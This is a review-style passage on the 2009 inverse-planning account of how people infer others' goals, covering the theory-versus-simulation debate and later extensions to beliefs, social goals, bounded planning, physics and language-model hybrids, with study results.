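The models depend on predicting what an agent with a given goal would do, and people might make this prediction in two ways. They might have a theory of how others act, which includes an assumption of rationality. Or they might imagine having the goal themselves and use their own planning to work out what they would do, which psychologists call simulation. In the 2009 article, Baker and colleagues write that they set out partly to formalise a theory, but that their models are compatible with both accounts.

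Saxe had already argued for a theory rather than simulation in *Against simulation* (2005), which begins with an example from physics. Many people wrongly think that a rubber ring leaving a spiral water slide will keep curving through the air. Someone who tested this with a small model slide might make errors, but they would be scattered around the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction suggest a mistaken theory.

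People make similar errors about each other. Saxe argues that people generally expect others to be more rational than they really are, which is why famous social psychology experiments are so surprising. People can also be too cynical. In one study, husbands and wives predicted that their partner would claim more responsibility for the good events in the marriage than for the bad ones, but people claimed responsibility for both about equally. Saxe is arguing against pure simulation, and she accepts that people may combine simulation with a theory that guides it.

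In his 2012 thesis, Baker uses this argument in favour of a theory of rational planning. He notes that simulation would give much the same predictions in the mazes, because people are probably good at finding their way around and expect others to be good at it too. A third possibility, that people have learned from experience how others tend to move, would also give similar predictions. The three accounts make different predictions when people's expectations do not match their own behaviour. If people expect others to be more rational than they are themselves, they are unlikely to be only simulating. Learned patterns should give only weak and uncertain predictions in unfamiliar situations. Baker still allows that people may use a mixture of all three.

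In *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, Short and Riggs (2016) propose that people fail to simulate the biases of others because they are not in the same emotional state. Their main example is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the experiment predicted that at most 3% would go that far. The students were calm and nobody in authority was pressing them to continue, so simulating the situation would not have reproduced the pressure to obey.

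If this is right, a calm person who simulates others would also expect them to be more rational than they are, so the error would no longer favour a theory over simulation. Researchers could test the proposal by putting observers under similar pressure, which should make their predictions more accurate.

Robert Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, objects that the theory account is uneconomical. If a person's own planning system is enough to infer goals, as the 2009 article concedes, the brain doesn't need to build and store a separate model of planning. On his account, observers start by assuming that others share their beliefs and desires, and correct this where necessary. Someone who sees a walker step around a puddle can use their own dislike of wet feet to explain it. This argument gives a reason to expect simulation, but it isn't evidence that people use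 it in the mazes.

Neither account has to involve planning every time. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit, so an observer who always assumed a rational plan would misread them.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a more direct test of simulation. Researchers could measure how each participant moves through a maze, fit a policy to those movements, and invert it. If people simulate, their own policy should predict how they interpret others' movements. The three experiments could not test this because the participants only watched.

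## How later research has used, extended and challenged the paper

The agents in the 2009 models see everything relevant, act alone and plan almost perfectly. Each has one of a limited number of goals and moves through a maze one square at a time. Researchers have since relaxed all of these assumptions.

### Agents who do not see everything

Suppose a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from him. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this think he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck. The 2009 models cannot produce this inference, because the student's goal, the Mexican truck, is not in the scene.

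Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used this task to test a model that infers beliefs as well as goals. It replaces the MDP with a partially observable one (a POMDP), in which the agent has to plan from what it believes about the world. For a single action, the inference is

P(B₀, B₁, D, X, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | X, B₀) × P(X | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

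Here S is the situation, X is what the agent sees, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after seeing it, D is its desires and A is its action. From right to left, the terms describe how the observer starts with a prior, works out what the agent would see from where it stands, updates the agent's beliefs, and calculates how likely the action would then be. That last step uses the same softmax as the 2009 paper.

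In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, participants could not see the trucks and inferred their locations from the path of someone who could. The researchers compared the full model with three alternatives. In TrueBelief, the agent always knows where the trucks are. In NoCost, walking carries no penalty. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and uses only which places the agent moves towards. The table gives the cross-validated correlations with people's ratings.

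| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

MotionHeuristic matched the full model on beliefs, but it needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and another 48 in the second. The full model explains all three kinds of judgment in the same way.

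The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenarios are variations on seven basic types. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no relation to them. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the agent's behaviour did not fit any rational plan, and these might have been the hardest for the model.

### Goals that involve other people

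Work on social goals began before the 2009 article. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum showed 20 people animations of two agents in a maze and asked whether each agent was approaching or avoiding the other. Some animations showed identical movements in mazes with gaps in different places, and people's answers changed with the gaps. For example, people were confident that an agent was approaching the other when it had ignored an exit behind it, but unsure when there was no exit. The planning model predicted these changes, and a rule based on movement alone did not.

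Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended the approach to helping and hindering. They defined a helper as an agent that benefits when another agent does:

helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer has a negative one. This definition of helping covers actions that look quite different, including pushing someone towards a goal, clearing an obstacle and stepping aside. Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one in a maze containing a flower and a tree, and judged what the large agent wanted. The researchers compared inverse planning with a regression on ten visual cues, such as the distance to each object.

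| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

For simple goals like those in the 2009 article, the cue-based regression did slightly better. But it was fitted to these participants' judgments and did not transfer well. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it only to scenarios without a movable boulder, its predictions for scenarios with a movable boulder had a correlation of only 0.42 with participants' judgments.

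People may also care how their actions look to others. In *Action understanding with presentational goals* (2026), Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg showed 100 people 16 short stories in which Red chooses a piece of fruit and leaves the rest for Green. In one story, both prefer apples. Red takes the only apple when nobody is looking, but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. Participants concluded that Red wanted Purple to think that Red liked Green.

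The model gives Red three sources of reward: the fruit, Green's enjoyment (which counts negatively if Red dislikes Green), and bringing Purple's opinion closer to what Red wants it to be. To calculate the third, Red has to imagine Purple using inverse planning on Red.

This model predicted people's judgments of what Red wanted Purple to think very well, with a typical cross-validated correlation of 0.95. The correlation was only 0.43 for judgments of how much Red cared what Purple thought. After seeing this, the researchers changed how the model predicted those judgments, mainly by assuming that about a third of participants used a shortcut and took Red to care if Red behaved differently when watched. The correlation rose to 0.95, but much of the improvement came from this shortcut, which involves no planning.

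A regression on features of the stories predicted average judgments about as well as the revised model. It was much worse at predicting the spread of answers, which matters because participants often disagreed.

### Agents who plan badly

A softmax agent makes mistakes at random, but people often make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead. Someone in a maze of locked doors might use their only key on the first door, then discover that they needed it to fetch two more. The 2009 mazes had no traps of this kind, but in a maze that did, one such mistake would make the 2009 model rule out the person's real goal for good. The model does not discount future costs, so an action that puts a goal permanently out of reach has an infinite cost, and a probability of zero if that were the person's goal.

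Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that searches for a plan until it has used up a limited, random amount of effort, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that stop fitting what it observes. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, so it doesn't need to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

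In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through a maze with doors, keys and gems. The new model's correlation with their judgments was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model based on the 2009 approach. In one example, the agent set off with one key and then turned back for another. People changed their minds about which gem the agent wanted, but the softmax model's inference stayed the same because it treated turning back as more random movement.

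The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only eight participants and the researchers used a standard noise setting for the softmax model. A model that resembles people is also not necessarily more accurate. In a separate test on the same kind of maze, the softmax model picked the right goal slightly more often after three quarters of the path (80% versus 74%), although it had the advantage of being given the routes in advance.

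Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, used the 2020 inference method to study when people choose to learn by watching others. Players looked for an amulet held by one of several wizards. Each step cost 3 points and asking a wizard cost 5, but watching another character take a step cost only 1. The other character might be heading for the right wizard, or might want something else entirely. The model watches as long as

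expected cost of watching + expected cost of the search afterwards < cost of searching now

Across four experiments with 298 participants, the model's predictions correlated with how long people watched at 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers set all the parameters in advance and kept them the same throughout, without fitting them to people's behaviour. This answers one objection to the 2009 article, which used different parameters for each experiment.

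However, people watched more than the model predicted. The study also uses the older assumption that the watched agent plans almost perfectly, which was true of the expert characters in the game. It therefore supports inverse planning in general but provides no evidence for the 2020 account of how people interpret poor planning.

### Observers who cannot consider everything

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, argue that when there are many ways to reach a goal, full inverse planning is too demanding for observers, who have limited time to think. In their experiment, an agent collected coloured parts to build an item. Some parts had several copies, so the agent could build the same item in different ways. Participants saw the beginning of the agent's route and rated four items it might be building.

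A full inverse planner considers every combination of parts. If the agent could have built an item with less effort using parts on the other side of the room, the planner treats that item as a less likely goal. Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far. Its correlation with the average ratings of 47 participants was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the full planner. The full planner also tended to do worse when the agent had more parts left to collect and there were more plans to consider.

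This is good evidence that people do not work through every possible plan. It is weaker evidence about how often inverse planning fails, because the researchers designed the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree. Their alternative also keeps Bayes' rule and the assumption that agents prefer more efficient plans, and the full model fit some participants better.

The number of possible goals causes a similar problem. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues cite two 2013 papers, by Kwisthout and van Rooij and by Blokpoel and colleagues, for the objection that goal inference is intractable if the observer has to check every goal, meaning that the calculation quickly becomes too long to be practical as the number of possible goals grows.

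They reply that people think of a few plausible goals and check only those. They tested this with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. With 9 to 11 blocks, there can be hundreds of possible words. If the player has stacked "ink", an observer may think of "pink". But if the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to take the T off to use the P. The model generates candidate words from the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that make the player's moves look inefficient.

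One hundred people played, and the researchers measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that kept only two guesses at a time scored highest, at 0.35. The version that checked every word scored 0.31, and guessing without planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and two groups of participants overlapped with each other by 0.44, so the best model still doesn't fully capture how people guess.

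The experiment shows how people could avoid an impossible calculation in a familiar setting by using what they already know about which letters tend to go together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open how people come up with candidate goals in other settings, and suggest that language models might supply the equivalent knowledge.

Other researchers have widened what can count as a goal. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent games with a ball and wrote each goal as a short program that awards points. Their early method takes a set of these goals and picks the one that best explains a player's shots.

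### Agents that push and pull

In the 2009 mazes, an agent that chooses an open square always gets there. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, created animations in which two agents of different sizes and strengths carry objects, block each other and fight over things. Their model, SIMPLE, guesses the agents' goals, relationship and strengths. It then simulates what would happen, using a planner and a physics engine, and compares the result with the animation:

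P(animation | guess) ∝ exp(−β × total difference between the animation and the simulation)

Unlike the β in the 2009 model, this one sets how closely the movements must match the simulation.

Two hundred people judged the agents' goals and whether their relationships were friendly, neutral or adversarial. SIMPLE's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. All three comparison models had correlations below 0.6: a neural network trained on these animations (SocialGNN), Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an inverse planner without physics.

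The planner without physics did poorly, which shows that assuming rational agents is not enough in these scenes. It often correctly classified two agents as ignoring each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals in those cases. When two agents pulled the same object in opposite directions, SocialGNN tended to misclassify the contest as cooperation, perhaps because the agents were moving together. SIMPLE was also less accurate than people in these contests, identifying 59% of the goals compared with 76%.

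The comparison with neural models covers only one trained network and one general model that newer ones have since replaced. SIMPLE is also slow because it needs many simulations for each scene. Ying and colleagues doubt that people run so many simulations when they understand a scene at a glance, and suggest training a neural network to imitate the calculation.

### Language models and learning what people want

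Some researchers now combine inverse planning with language models to give machines a theory of mind. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list 20 hypotheses about which restaurants an agent prefers. At each step, GPT-4o estimated how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the researchers combined the estimates using Bayes' rule.

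In one test, the agent passed a Chinese restaurant, found that a Japanese one was closed, and went back. The combined system assigned a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the agent liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the probabilities directly, it assigned the same hypothesis 1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do without help.

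This method keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the planner with a language model's judgment. It can cover situations that nobody has described as an MDP, but it may be wrong in ways that are harder to check. According to the 2026 study of physical scenes, most such hybrids work from symbolic descriptions of states and actions, and it is unclear whether they can handle continuous movement.

Inverse planning is also relevant to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people actually want. One approach is to infer what people want from their behaviour, often by assuming that they choose actions according to a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn in a 2020 paper that such systems need to understand how people fail. Otherwise they may conclude that someone who didn't reach a goal never wanted it.

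The approach predates the 2009 article. Ng and Russell published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, Baker's first model of goal inference appeared in 2005, and Ramachandran and Amir published a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The 2009 article added the comparison with human judgments and the models of changing goals and subgoals.

"Action understanding as inverse planning" tested how people interpret others' actions, not how people act, so a machine that copied its model might match human observers' judgments and still be wrong about what someone wants.

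### What researchers cite it for

Recent papers still cite the 2009 article for the basic idea that people understand actions by inverting a model of rational planning. Btesh and colleagues cite it for this alongside the 2017 article, as does the 2026 study of physical scenes. The 2024 study of word guessing cites it for the principle of rational action and as an example of a model that assumes a small, fixed set of goals.

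Researchers who study beliefs often rely on Baker and colleagues' later papers. Ying and colleagues cite the 2017 article for the framework behind their wizard game, and Gelpí and colleagues adapted their restaurant task from a 2011 conference paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum on inferring beliefs and desires together. Researchers sometimes don't distinguish the later papers from the 2009 one. For example, Gelpí and colleagues credit the 2009 and 2011 papers, among others, with treating theory of mind as reasoning about a partially observable world, but the agents in the 2009 models can see everything.
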